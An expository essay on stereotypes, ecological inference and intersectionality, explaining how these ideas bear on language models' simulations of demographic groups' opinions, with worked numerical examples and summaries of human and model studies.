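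The model predicts the worst errors when groups are similar. If two groups share the same most common trait, the most distinctive trait of at least one of them must be a less common one. When groups differ greatly, a group's most distinctive trait is often also its most common, so the stereotype is roughly right, as with the belief that Swedes are blond.

For answers on a scale, the model implies approximately that

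believed average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

where γ measures the strength of the distortion. Applying this to both groups multiplies the gap between them by 1 + 2γ, so a γ of 0.5 doubles it. The effect on spread is less obvious. If answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the weighting formula pushes the curves apart and leaves their width unchanged. If the groups have the same average but one is more varied, the model predicts that people will exaggerate how varied it is. It therefore explains exaggerated gaps without implying that people always see groups as uniform.

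Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea with cartoon children in coloured T-shirts. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple and 12 in green, beside 25 boys. Some participants saw boys in the same mix of colours, while others saw boys in purple and blue, so that only girls wore green. The girls were identical in both versions. When the less common colour was distinctive of a group, 46% of participants took it for that group's most common colour, compared with 35% when it was not. The researchers' other experiments of this kind mostly agreed with the prediction when they used simple categories such as colours, but gave weaker support when they used ordered categories.

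Researchers have also used two sets of survey data on American politics to compare people's beliefs about political groups with the groups' actual views. In one, people described their own moral views and those of a typical liberal or conservative. In the other, from the American National Election Studies, people placed themselves and the two parties on seven-point scales. The believed gap between the two sides was larger than the real one in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 scale points. Beliefs also tended to be more distorted on questions where extreme positions were more distinctive of conservatives.

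The election data are a slightly unfair test, because they compare where people place a party with where its supporters place themselves. A party's politicians may be more extreme than its voters, and someone who answered with the politicians in mind would appear to exaggerate. The moral questionnaire avoids this problem because its questions were about a typical liberal or conservative, and the results showed a similar exaggeration.

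### What Americans believe about the two parties

In *The Parties in Our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2018) surveyed 1,000 Americans about facts that are easier to check, asking them to estimate how many supporters of each party belong to groups that people associate with it.

| Party and group | True share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9% | 41.9% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 10.5% | 39.3% |
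| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 2.2% | 38.2% |
| Republicans who are 65 or older | 21.3% | 39.1% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 35.7% | 40.4% |

On average, respondents overestimated these shares by 342%. The average is this high largely because of rich Republicans, whose true share is so small that respondents overestimated it by more than 1,600%. Without them, the average is about 157%.

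People misjudged the makeup of both parties, but they were less accurate about the other party than their own. Democrats thought that 44% of Republicans earned over $250,000, while Republicans thought it was 33%. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed politics most closely had the most distorted beliefs. Ahler and Sood suggest that media portrayals of the parties may be responsible, although the survey can't establish this. If they are right, the same portrayals are likely to appear in the text language models learn from.

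Another possible explanation, unrelated to parties, is that people overestimate the size of small groups in general. The polling company YouGov found that Americans put the share of gay and lesbian adults at 30%, when the true figure is about 3%. The 30% estimate is close to the one for gay, lesbian and bisexual Democrats in the table. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition*, attribute such errors to how people handle uncertainty. People who have little idea of a group's size move their estimate towards what seems a typical size, so they overestimate small groups. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that people from small groups also stand out in perception and memory, so the error isn't just a product of answering surveys.

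Ahler and Sood ran an experiment to rule out several explanations of this kind. Paying people for nearly correct answers did not make them more accurate, so they were probably reporting what they believed. Making the estimates for all groups add up to 100% reduced the average error only from 23 points to about 21. Showing people each group's true share of the population did not help.

The strongest evidence is that respondents underestimated groups that do not fit a party's image. Respondents who had to make their figures add up to 100% thought that 12% of Republicans were non-Christian or had no religion (the true figure is 19%) and that 42% of Democrats were white (the true figure is 60%). A general tendency to overestimate small groups should have raised the Republican estimate. Only about 50 people answered for each party in this part of the experiment, but the errors follow the parties'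 stereotypes, a pattern that uncertainty alone would not produce. Uncertainty could still explain part of the overestimates in the table.

### Seeing other groups as all alike

Research on exaggeration mostly concerns averages and shares, while a separate line of research concerns perceived variation within a group. *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* (Judd et al., 1995) defines out-group homogeneity as the tendency to see members of a group one doesn't belong to as less diverse and more stereotypical than they see themselves. Psychologists including Bernadette Park, Myron Rothbart and Charles Judd established the effect in a series of studies from the early 1980s.

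When insiders and outsiders disagree about how varied a group is, the insiders aren't necessarily right, because they might overstate their own variety. Judd, Ryan and Park (1991), in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, therefore compared both views with the spread of self-ratings in random samples of each group's members. On separate measures, people underestimated the variety of other groups relative to their own and overestimated how stereotypical other groups were.

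### Applying the same questions to language models

These methods also apply to simulated groups, and they show why a correct average is not enough. Suppose two groups rate a politician from 0 to 100, and a model reproduces both averages exactly but makes the members of each group too similar. The figures below are hypothetical and assume bell-shaped distributions.

| | Averages of groups A and B | Standard deviation within each group | Members of A who rate the politician below 50 | Variation explained by group |
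|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 and 50 | 25 | 34% | 4% |
| Simulation | 60 and 50 | 10 | 16% | 20% |

The simulation gets the averages and the gap right, but it leaves out more than half of the people in group A who dislike the politician, and group membership explains five times as much of the variation as it should. Comparing averages would not detect this caricature. ChatGPT made a milder version of this error in the study by Bisbee and colleagues, where its average ratings were plausible but its ratings varied too little. The error can't occur on a single yes-or-no question, because a group's average then determines its spread.

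Models resemble people most on political labels. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the formulas of Bordalo and colleagues to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They asked the models where each party stands on an issue, the same question the election survey asks people. The models often got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size, and on the election questions they exaggerated more than human respondents did. Copying the average human belief would not produce that result. The study has the same weakness as the human data, because it compares where a party is placed with the views of its supporters. It also tested what models report about parties, not how they answer as party members.

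People and language models also seem roughly alike in which group differences they exaggerate. People exaggerate political differences, but when they misjudge racial and gender differences, they more often understate them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found the largest exaggeration when they grouped simulated people by political views, while most models in Wang, Shan and Ku's experiment, which left politics out of the profiles, made gaps too small. The parallel is suggestive at best, because the studies of people mostly asked for beliefs about groups, whereas the models answered as individuals, and some simulated gaps by education were very large.

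The representativeness model also fits much of the free text that language models write for personas. Words such as "kimchi" and "ancestor" mark what is distinctive about a group, even if most of its members would seldom use them when describing themselves. But a language model could produce the same words without anything like human recall, by matching text that mentions a group mainly when discussing its distinctive features.

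Out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see other groups as more uniform than one's own, is a weaker analogy. Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts about racial minorities were more alike than its texts about White Americans, which is how those groups might look to a White observer. But a language model has no group of its own, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested produced too little variety for every identity, including White people and men. Out-group homogeneity can't explain uniformity that affects every group.

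People and models also seem to differ in how they use information about an individual. According to Jussim and colleagues, people's judgements of a person correlate at about 0.7 on average with useful information about that person. The effect of stereotypes averages no more than 0.1, rising to 0.25 when people know nothing else about the person. In Wang, Shan and Ku's experiment, models given eight of a person's own answers still followed the demographic label. The two results are not directly comparable, because the human studies often supplied information that bore directly on the judgement, and the eight survey answers may not have done so. They do suggest that some models may stereotype more than people do.

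An experiment could test whether representativeness explains models' caricatures. In the account of human stereotypes, a group's stereotype depends on which group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues note that red hair distinguishes the Irish from other Europeans, while Catholicism distinguishes them from the Scots. If models work in a similar way, an Irish persona should change when the prompt mentions Scots instead of other Europeans. None of the label-changing experiments described earlier varied the comparison group.

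## What group figures can and cannot say about one person

An accurate average for a group can still mislead readers about one of its members, or about members who also belong to another group. Ecological inference means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. "Ecological" refers to people's surroundings, because the groups are usually places such as states or voting precincts. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds among individuals.

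### Relationships that reverse between groups and individuals

The best-known demonstration dates from 1950, when Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to study birthplace and illiteracy. Across states, the correlation between the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals, the correlation was +0.118. Among people aged 10 and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong data for the states. The corrected figure is −0.46, which is still negative.)

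The sign reversed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Hypothetical figures for two states of equal size show how this works:

| | Foreign-born share | Illiteracy among foreign-born | Illiteracy among native-born | Overall illiteracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| State B | 2% | 10% | 8% | 8.0% |

Immigrants are more likely to be illiterate than natives in both states. State A still has less illiteracy overall because its natives are much more literate than the other state's. Someone who saw only each state's foreign-born share and overall illiteracy rate would wrongly conclude that immigrants are less likely to be illiterate than natives.

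Robinson also gave an equation that connects the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is

r = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within

Here *r* is the correlation across individuals, r_between is the correlation across area averages, and r_within is the average correlation inside areas. The terms η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of variation in the two traits explained by area, the same measure used earlier for group labels. If people differ much more within areas than between them, r_between has little influence on *r*, and the two correlations can have opposite signs.

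Even when correlations across individuals and across groups have the same sign, they can differ in size. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine divisions. Averaging over a large area cancels out most of the differences between individuals, so correlations between averages are usually stronger.

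The 2004 American presidential election is a more recent example. George W. Bush, a Republican, won the fifteen poorest states, while the Democrat John Kerry won most of the richest. Rich voters still favored Bush, however. *Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* (Gelman, Shor and colleagues, 2007) cites exit polls in which his support rose steadily from 36% of voters earning under $15,000 to 62% of those earning over $200,000. Incomes vary far more within states than average income varies between them, so the pattern within states determines the national relationship between income and voting.

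Gelman and colleagues also found that the relationship between income and voting depended on the state. Richer people were much more likely to vote Republican in Mississippi, the poorest state, but income made almost no difference in Connecticut, the richest. When the researchers removed Black respondents to check whether race explained this difference between the states, it shrank by about half. Even a correct national figure for rich voters would therefore be a poor guide to rich voters in Connecticut.

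### Bounds, regression and King's combination

Sometimes researchers have only group totals. Because ballots are secret, officials can report how many votes each candidate received in a precinct but not how each racial group voted. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, use two made-up precincts to compare ways of estimating the missing figures:

| | Black voters | White voters | Democratic votes | Republican votes |
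|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct 1 | 150 | 350 | 300 | 200 |
| Precinct 2 | 350 | 430 | 400 | 380 |

In 1953, Duncan and Davis proposed working out which answers are possible. In precinct 1, Black voters can have cast at most 150 of the 300 Democratic votes, so at least 150 of the 350 White voters (43%) must have voted Democratic. At most 300 of them (86%) can have done so. Support among Black voters could be anything from 0% to 100%. In general, if a group makes up a share *x* of the population, and a share *y* of everyone supports something, support within the group must lie between

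max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x) and min(1, y / x)

These bounds assume only that the totals are accurate, but they are often too wide to be useful. They are narrowest for groups that make up most of the population. In Duncan and Davis's example, 8.2% of Chicago's employed women worked in domestic service in 1940. The totals show that the figure for white women, who were 93% of these women, was between 1.6% and 8.8%. For nonwhite women, it could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. Group totals are likely to give similarly wide bounds for other minorities.

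Goodman showed in the same year how a regression could give a single estimate. It requires a constancy assumption, that members of a group vote the same way on average wherever they live. If *B* and *W* are the shares of Black and White voters who voted Democratic, the two precincts give two equations:

0.300B + 0.700W = 0.600

0.449B + 0.551W = 0.513

The solution is about 19% for Black voters and 78% for White voters. With many precincts, the researcher fits a straight line relating the Democratic vote to the Black share of the population, then extends it to an imaginary precinct where everyone is Black.

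Freedman and colleagues later proposed a neighbourhood model, which assumes that Black and White voters in the same precinct vote alike. They meant it as a demonstration of how much the assumption matters. Applied to these precincts, it gives very different results:

| Method | Assumption | Democratic support, Black voters | Democratic support, White voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | None | 0% to 100% | 26% to 90% |
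| Goodman's regression | Each group votes the same way everywhere | 19% | 78% |
| Neighbourhood model | Both groups in a precinct vote alike | 54% | 55% |

Both sets of estimates fit the totals exactly, so the totals cannot show which is right. Cho and Manski explain that adding precincts does not solve this, because each one adds one equation and two unknowns. Goodman himself warned that regression on group data could reveal individual behaviour only in "very special circumstances".

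When Goodman's assumption fails, a regression can mislead, as it would for the 1968 presidential election. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) plot county votes for George Wallace, a segregationist candidate. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, so a regression would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But a survey at the time found that only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for him. The pattern arose because White voters supported Wallace more strongly in counties with larger Black populations.

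In a 1997 book, the political scientist Gary King proposed a method that he describes in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* as combining the bounds with Goodman's regression. It lets each group's voting rate differ between precincts but assumes that the rates cluster around a single centre in a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%, and it keeps each precinct's estimates within that precinct's bounds. Goodman's regression, by contrast, can produce impossible figures. In one Wisconsin example from Kuriwaki and McCartan, it implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican candidate for Congress. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), King's method can use the limits on what is possible, but in exchange it makes an assumption about how precincts scatter around the average, which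 Goodman's regression does not.

King argued that his assumption was reasonable because the areas in a data set usually have much in common. Cho and Manski replied that he gave no empirical evidence for it, and that if it is wrong, both the estimates and their stated uncertainty are unreliable. They also cited simulations in which his method and ordinary regression nearly always gave almost the same answer. Freedman and colleagues had made similar criticisms of the method. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, King (1999) welcomed the interesting issues their review raised but said it misrepresented others.

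According to Kuriwaki and McCartan, King's main model and Goodman's regression both rest on the assumption that a group's behaviour does not vary systematically with its share of the local population. Researchers can relax this assumption by comparing only places that are alike in things such as income or distance from a city, but they can't tell from totals alone whether they have included everything that matters. An impossible estimate is a sign that the assumption may be false, but it can also be false when the estimate is plausible.

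Kuriwaki and McCartan could check the methods in North Carolina, where public records list each voter's race and party registration. They gave each method only the totals for 2,465 precincts. In reality, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points, and the other three methods also overstated it. Adding information about income, education, age, population density and distance from a city reduced the error by 6 points.

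The regression overestimated the gap partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts, which influence the regression line most, were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere. This calculation exaggerated a gap without involving any stereotypes, so when a language model exaggerates a gap, a stereotype in its training text is only one possible explanation.

Other researchers accept a range instead of a single figure and narrow it using weaker assumptions that are easier to defend. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) assumes only the direction of certain relationships, not their size. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) allows a group's voting rate to rise or fall in a straight line with the group's share of the precinct.

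### A person who belongs to two groups

The same arithmetic applies to an intersectional group, such as young women. Suppose a population is split equally among women under 30, women over 30, men under 30 and men over 30. A survey finds that 60% of women and 40% of men support a policy, as do 60% of people under 30 and 40% of people over 30. These figures are consistent with any level of support among women under 30 from 40% to 100%.

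Call that share *a*. Young and older women are equally numerous and average 60%, so support among older women must be 120% − *a*. Support among young men must also be 120% − *a*, because young people average 60%. Men average 40%, so support among older men must be

80% − (120% − a) = a − 40%

No group can have less than 0% support, so *a* must be at least 40%, and it can't be above 100%. Every value in between fits the survey:

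| | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 40% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Additive prediction | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Highest possible | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The additive prediction starts from overall support of 50% and adds 10 points for being a woman and 10 for being young. It assumes that age makes the same 20-point difference among women as among men. If support among young women is as low as it could be, they are 40 points less supportive than older women, while young men are 80 points more supportive than older men. This may be unlikely, but separate figures for women and young people can't rule it out.

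Adding a third trait makes a profile more specific, but it can also widen the range of support levels consistent with the single-group figures. Suppose half the population also lives in cities, where support is 60%, and half in the countryside, where it is 40%, and that all eight combinations of traits are equally common. The additive prediction for young women in cities is 80%, but the single-group figures allow anything from 10% to 100%.

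This limit applies equally to a statistician, a polling company and a language model, because the figures don't contain the necessary information. Surveying more people wouldn't help if the survey still reported only the separate totals. A reliable figure for young women would answer the question and determine the other three figures in the two-trait example. If the survey includes only a few young women, partial pooling can combine their answers with a prediction from the larger groups. Whether the additive prediction is usually close for real groups is a separate, empirical question.

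### Three different mistakes

Warnings about using group data often fail to distinguish three mistakes, which someone could make about a rich voter in Connecticut in 2004. The first is to infer an individual relationship from group averages, such as concluding that rich people vote Democratic because rich states do. The second is to treat a correct group average as certain, such as concluding that this voter chose Bush because 62% of the highest earners did. The third is to assume that the effects of belonging to two groups add up, such as adding the national effect of a high income to Connecticut's average vote. That would overstate this person's chance of voting Republican, because income made so little difference in Connecticut.

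Group-conditioned models most clearly risk treating an average as certain, and Chen and colleagues' models came close to this when they gave nearly identical answers to repeated profiles. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests a reason why persona prompts have had mixed success at predicting individuals. Simulating a group's members requires the whole distribution of their views, not just the one number needed to estimate their average.

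A group's average may not describe a typical member. Suppose 80% of group A score 40 on a test and the rest score 95, while half of group B score 45 and half score 55. Group A has the higher average (51 versus 50), but a random member of A scores lower than a random member of B 80% of the time.

Group averages also apply only to people chosen at random from the group. After the 2004 election for governor of Washington state, challengers argued that people who voted illegally had voted like the rest of their precincts. An expert witness compared this to estimating the baseball star Ichiro Suzuki's batting average from his team's, and the judge rejected the challengers' argument. People who use a particular chatbot may likewise differ from others of their age and sex.

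A model that treats a group's average as certain for every member it simulates also changes the correlations between opinions. Suppose two parties are equally large, one supports two policies more than the other does, and party explains 10% of the variation in each opinion. If the correlation within each party is 0.1, Robinson's equation gives a correlation across individuals of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. If party explains 60% of the variation in the simulated opinions, the correlation rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64, even though the correlation within each party is still 0.1. This could help explain the overly strong correlations that Barrie and Cerina found.

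A model may also infer how traits are related in individuals from group averages, especially if its training text about a group is mainly commentary. Gelman and colleagues note that journalists often wrote about rich counties voting Democratic, a pattern concentrated in states near the national media, such as New York and Maryland. But training text can also include individual-level data, such as interviews, personal posts and public survey files. A model trained on many people's accounts of both their income and their vote does not have to infer the relationship from state totals.

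Ordinary training may make poor use of the links between one person's views. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, point out that language models learn from separate texts without accounting for which ones the same person wrote. If someone writes about church in one post and taxes in another, the model gets no direct evidence that one person holds both views. Soni and colleagues call this a form of ecological fallacy. They found that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts in the context of the same person's other writing worked better than standard fine-tuning.

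When a prompt contains several labels, a model may treat the combined group as the sum of its parts. It can avoid this for young women, for example, if it has learned enough about them in particular. Otherwise it has to make an assumption, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model had learned the figure for young women or inferred it from what it had learned about women and young people separately.

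## People who belong to several groups

Separate figures for women and for Black workers can hide what happens to Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed this in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), using the example of a lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. When it laid off workers by seniority during a recession, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system prolonged the effects of the earlier discrimination.

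The court considered sex and race separately. General Motors had hired women before 1964, and although those women were white, the court saw no sex discrimination for the seniority system to prolong. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was about Black women specifically, but the court would not let them combine race and sex in one claim.

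Comparing groups by sex and by race separately can miss this kind of exclusion. Suppose 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 40% of every group except Black women, of whom it hires none. Overall, it hires 36% of women and 40% of men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It hires 20% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, which does look like discrimination but wrongly suggests that Black men did worse than white men.

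In another case, a court made the opposite mistake when a Black woman named Moore accused Hughes Helicopters of discrimination in promotions. Men held 98.2% of the company's highest-level jobs in 1979, but the court would not let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone. The court noted that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, so the sample was too small to prove anything.

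Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where cars may come from one direction or from several. A Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, the combined effects of both, or discrimination against Black women in particular. Crenshaw also makes a stronger general claim, that Black women's experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. The four possibilities are easier to apply to survey answers than this claim, because they leave open whether adding the separate effects of each identity correctly predicts how a given group answers a given question. However, her argument is about how institutions treat people, and people who are treated differently don't necessarily hold different opinions.

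White men are an intersectional group too. Crenshaw points out that when white men sue for "reverse discrimination", they usually combine race and sex as the General Motors plaintiffs did, since the employer has not disadvantaged white women or Black men. She knew of no case of a court rejecting such a claim for combining them. She argues that this is because courts treat white men as the norm, so their claims don't look like combinations.

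### Three approaches to categories

Intersectionality is the study of how group memberships such as race, sex and class work together. *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (McCall, 2005) divides this research into three approaches by how researchers treat categories.

Anticategorical researchers reject fixed categories because they think social life is too complex for them and that drawing boundaries between groups helps create inequality. Intracategorical researchers study one neglected group, such as Black women or Latina domestic workers, in depth and look for the variety within it. Intercategorical researchers, including McCall, provisionally accept existing categories and measure the inequalities among all the groups those categories define.

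Most tests of persona prompts are intercategorical. They accept a survey's categories and can show that a simulated gap between groups is the wrong size. An intracategorical researcher, who studies differences within a group, would be more likely to notice that a hundred simulated Black women all tell the same story. The anticategorical objection is to the list of labels itself, because a test that relies on existing categories can't detect errors about people those categories leave out. Lutz and colleagues, for example, simulated 15 combinations of race and gender in free text but could check only eight against survey answers, because the survey data did not cover non-binary or Middle Eastern people.

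McCall also reports the sociologist Irene Browne's suggestion that researchers treat complex differences between groups as a hypothesis. Broad categories may sometimes describe their members about as well as narrower ones do.

### People who are typical of neither group

One reason to expect errors about combined groups is that people tend to picture a group through its most typical members. If they picture the typical woman as white and the typical Black person as a man, Black women fit neither picture. Others then overlook people with two or more disadvantaged identities or find them harder to remember, which psychologists call intersectional invisibility.

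The invisibility of people who belong to two groups seems to depend partly on whether the observer thinks the identities go together. In *Intersectional invisibility*, Sternberg, Badea and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 397 participants had to remember statements by different people. Participants made more errors about the statements of North African gay men if they believed that being gay and being North African were highly incongruent.

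Stereotypes of an ethnic group tend to resemble stereotypes of its men more than those of its women. In *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013), the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau had students list the traits people associate with ethnic groups, with men and women, and with combinations such as Black women. Of the 15 traits students listed most often for Black men, 12 were also among the top 15 for Black people in general, compared with only five of the top 15 for Black women. This pattern may not hold for every group, since other research suggests that people associate East Asians more strongly with women.

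The students also gave some combined groups traits that they had given to neither parent group. *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a W. W. Norton textbook account of the study, reports that they described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family-oriented and housewives, but not Middle Eastern men or Middle Eastern people in general. Those traits could come from a stereotype of women, so this example alone doesn't show that people do more than add two stereotypes together. Crenshaw gives a clearer case. A common account of sex stereotypes holds that people see men as powerful and women as passive, but she argues that Americans don't see Black men as powerful or Black women as passive. Adding these stereotypes of men and women to a stereotype of Black people would therefore get both groups wrong.

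### Testing whether effects add up

The stereotype of people who belong to several groups may not be the sum of the stereotypes of each group, even if the real differences between groups are additive. To test whether the real differences are additive, researchers can use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), which sorts people into every combination of the chosen traits and fits two statistical models.

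The first model splits the variation in an outcome into a part between the combined groups (*B*) and a part within them (*W*), as eta-squared does. The second model adds a separate effect for each trait, such as one for each ethnic group and one for each age band. Some variation between the groups usually remains because their averages depart from the additive prediction. If *R* is that remaining variation, the additive share of the differences between groups is

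(B − R) / B

For example, suppose four ethnic groups and five age bands make 20 combined groups, whose members rate their trust in doctors from 0 to 100. The variance is 400 within the combined groups and 30 between them, so a person's combined group explains 30/430, or 7%, of the total variance. If adding the separate effects of ethnicity and age accounts for 27 of that 30, then 90% of the variance between groups is additive.

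Health researchers have applied MAIHDA to many outcomes and have often found that most of the variation between combined groups is additive. This suggests that an additive prediction is a sensible starting point when little is known about a combined group, though it may be wrong for some groups.

A high additive share can hide a large exception. In the example, 19 of the 20 groups might fit the additive pattern exactly, while the last averages 10 points below it. If the groups are the same size, this exception alone would leave a variance of 3. The additive share would still be 90% of the differences between groups, but someone who relied on the additive pattern would be wrong about the group that most needed attention.

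The method can also understate an exception when a group is small, because it uses partial pooling. For a group of *n* people, the weight on the group's observed departure from the additive prediction is

nR / (nR + W)

With *R* at 3 and *W* at 400, a group of 20 people gets a weight of 60/460, or 13%. If its members average 10 points below the prediction, the method estimates a departure of only 1.3 points. With 500 people, the weight rises to 79% and the estimate to 7.9 points. Shrinking small groups' estimates prevents many false alarms, since the average of 20 people can easily be several points off by chance. But a small estimated interaction for a small group is weak evidence that no interaction exists.

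For yes-or-no questions, whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose 10% of people with neither of two traits support a policy, and 25% of people with only one of them do. In percentage points, each trait adds 15, so the additive prediction for people with both is 40%. Statistical models of yes-or-no answers usually use odds. Each trait triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, so the prediction for people with both is 1:1, or 50%. If the real figure is 50%, an analyst using percentage points will find an interaction of 10 points, while an analyst using odds will find none in the same data.

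### What models write about combined groups

If real differences are mostly additive but stereotypes often aren't, a language model that has learned the stereotypes may give combined groups distinctive traits that their members don't have. Lutz and colleagues published the ten most frequent marked words for each combination of race and gender, so we can look for such traits there. The table compares the lists for women and men. The first column of words is complete, and the other two are selections.

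| Group | In both the women's and men's lists | Women's list only | Men's list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | African, strength, resilience, rich, justice | sister, daughter, ancestors | brother, son, community |
| Hispanic | proud, Spanish, American, Latin, mi | Latina, mujer, vibrant, warm | hombre, family, salsa |
| Middle Eastern | rich, heritage, faith | modernity, warmth, independent | hospitality, ancient, strong |
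| Asian | heritage | petite, delicate, modern | martial, respect, traditional |

The Black and Hispanic personas look roughly additive. The personas of women and men share half their words, and several of the other words are male and female versions of each other, such as "sister" and "brother" or "mujer" and "hombre" (Spanish for "woman" and "man").

Asian personas follow a different pattern. The top-ten word lists for Asian women and Asian men share only "heritage", and the women's list contains far more words about appearance. "Petite" and "delicate" are on the list for Asian women but not on the list for White women, which includes "blonde", "slender" and "yoga". These two words seem to come from the combination of Asian and woman, although a word missing from a top-ten list could have ranked eleventh.

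Students in Ghavami and Peplau's study described Middle Eastern women as quiet housewives, while the models wrote about their independence and modernity. A developer's efforts to make a model inoffensive could cause this by encouraging it to contradict familiar stereotypes. But a persona who keeps insisting on her independence is still shaped by the stereotype, and may sound no more like a real person than the quiet housewife does.

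In the non-binary personas, the gender label dominates the racial one. "Gender", "identity" and "binary" are among the top ten words for all five racial groups. Race adds only a few words, such as "blackness" or "latinx".

The survey answers in the same study show the opposite. For OLMo 2 7B, the model with the best results, the average distance from real opinion ranged from 0.12 to 0.16 across the eight groups, but within each racial group the distances for women and men differed by no more than 0.01. The model could still be wrong about how women and men differ, because its errors for the two could be equally large but in opposite directions.

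Random answers had a distance of 0.25, and two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse. Llama gave a single option a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases. It was good at finding the overall majority opinion, so its main fault was giving the other options almost no probability.

### Giving a model one label or two

Adding a second label to a prompt makes the description more specific but doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found that even single labels did not consistently improve predictions for the groups it tested. Naming an ethnic group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black participants' ratings of offensive text but had no effect on GPT-4.

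Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, extended the test to pairs of labels and 23 open-weight models. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. Each prompt gave zero, one or two demographic traits, drawn from gender, age, race and education. The paper compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

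The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that members of the group had given the same text. Their measure is

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move to match) / 4

A score of 1 means the two distributions are the same, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale. The effect of a profile is the score with the profile minus the score without it, both measured against the same people's ratings.

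One Reddit comment shows why the researchers compared whole distributions of ratings. Four men and four women rated it, and both groups had the same average. The men's ratings were all near the middle, while two of the women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Given a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", the women's most common answer, and so failed to reproduce most of their disagreement.

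On average, a demographic profile helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, hurt five and left two unchanged, but the effects differed greatly between groups. In the models that the researchers could compare with a version without instruction tuning, telling the model to answer as a Black person reduced its similarity to Black people's ratings by 0.033. The reduction was 0.036 for Black women and 0.019 for Black men, while the profile of a White man increased similarity by 0.009. The combined effects of race and gender were less negative than the sum of their separate effects.

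Similarity fell most for offensiveness. The Black profile reduced it by 0.074, and the profile of a Black woman reduced it by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. A drop of 0.087 means that the profile moved the model's ratings an average of about a third of a step further from Black women's ratings.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that combined profiles amplify the harm, but their comparison doesn't quite test that. They scored the "Black" profile against all Black raters and the "Black woman" profile against Black women only. To find out whether adding "woman" makes a model worse at representing Black women, they would have to score both profiles against Black women's ratings. In the published figures, each profile did worse than no profile for the group it named, which is reason enough for caution.

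The profiles seem to have shifted the ratings in a general direction more than they conveyed what a particular group thinks. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the average for everyone, yet the label "woman" raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.039. Black raters' ratings were 0.052 above the average, and the label "Black" raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more similarity it lost (a correlation of −0.93).

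Demographic profiles can also improve accuracy by accident, when they shift a model's ratings in the same direction for most groups. The models rated the politeness of emails at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for people. Profiles tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to human ratings overall. But only 5 of the 11 profiles of race, gender or both moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. The improvement in accuracy therefore does not show that the models could predict how the groups differed.

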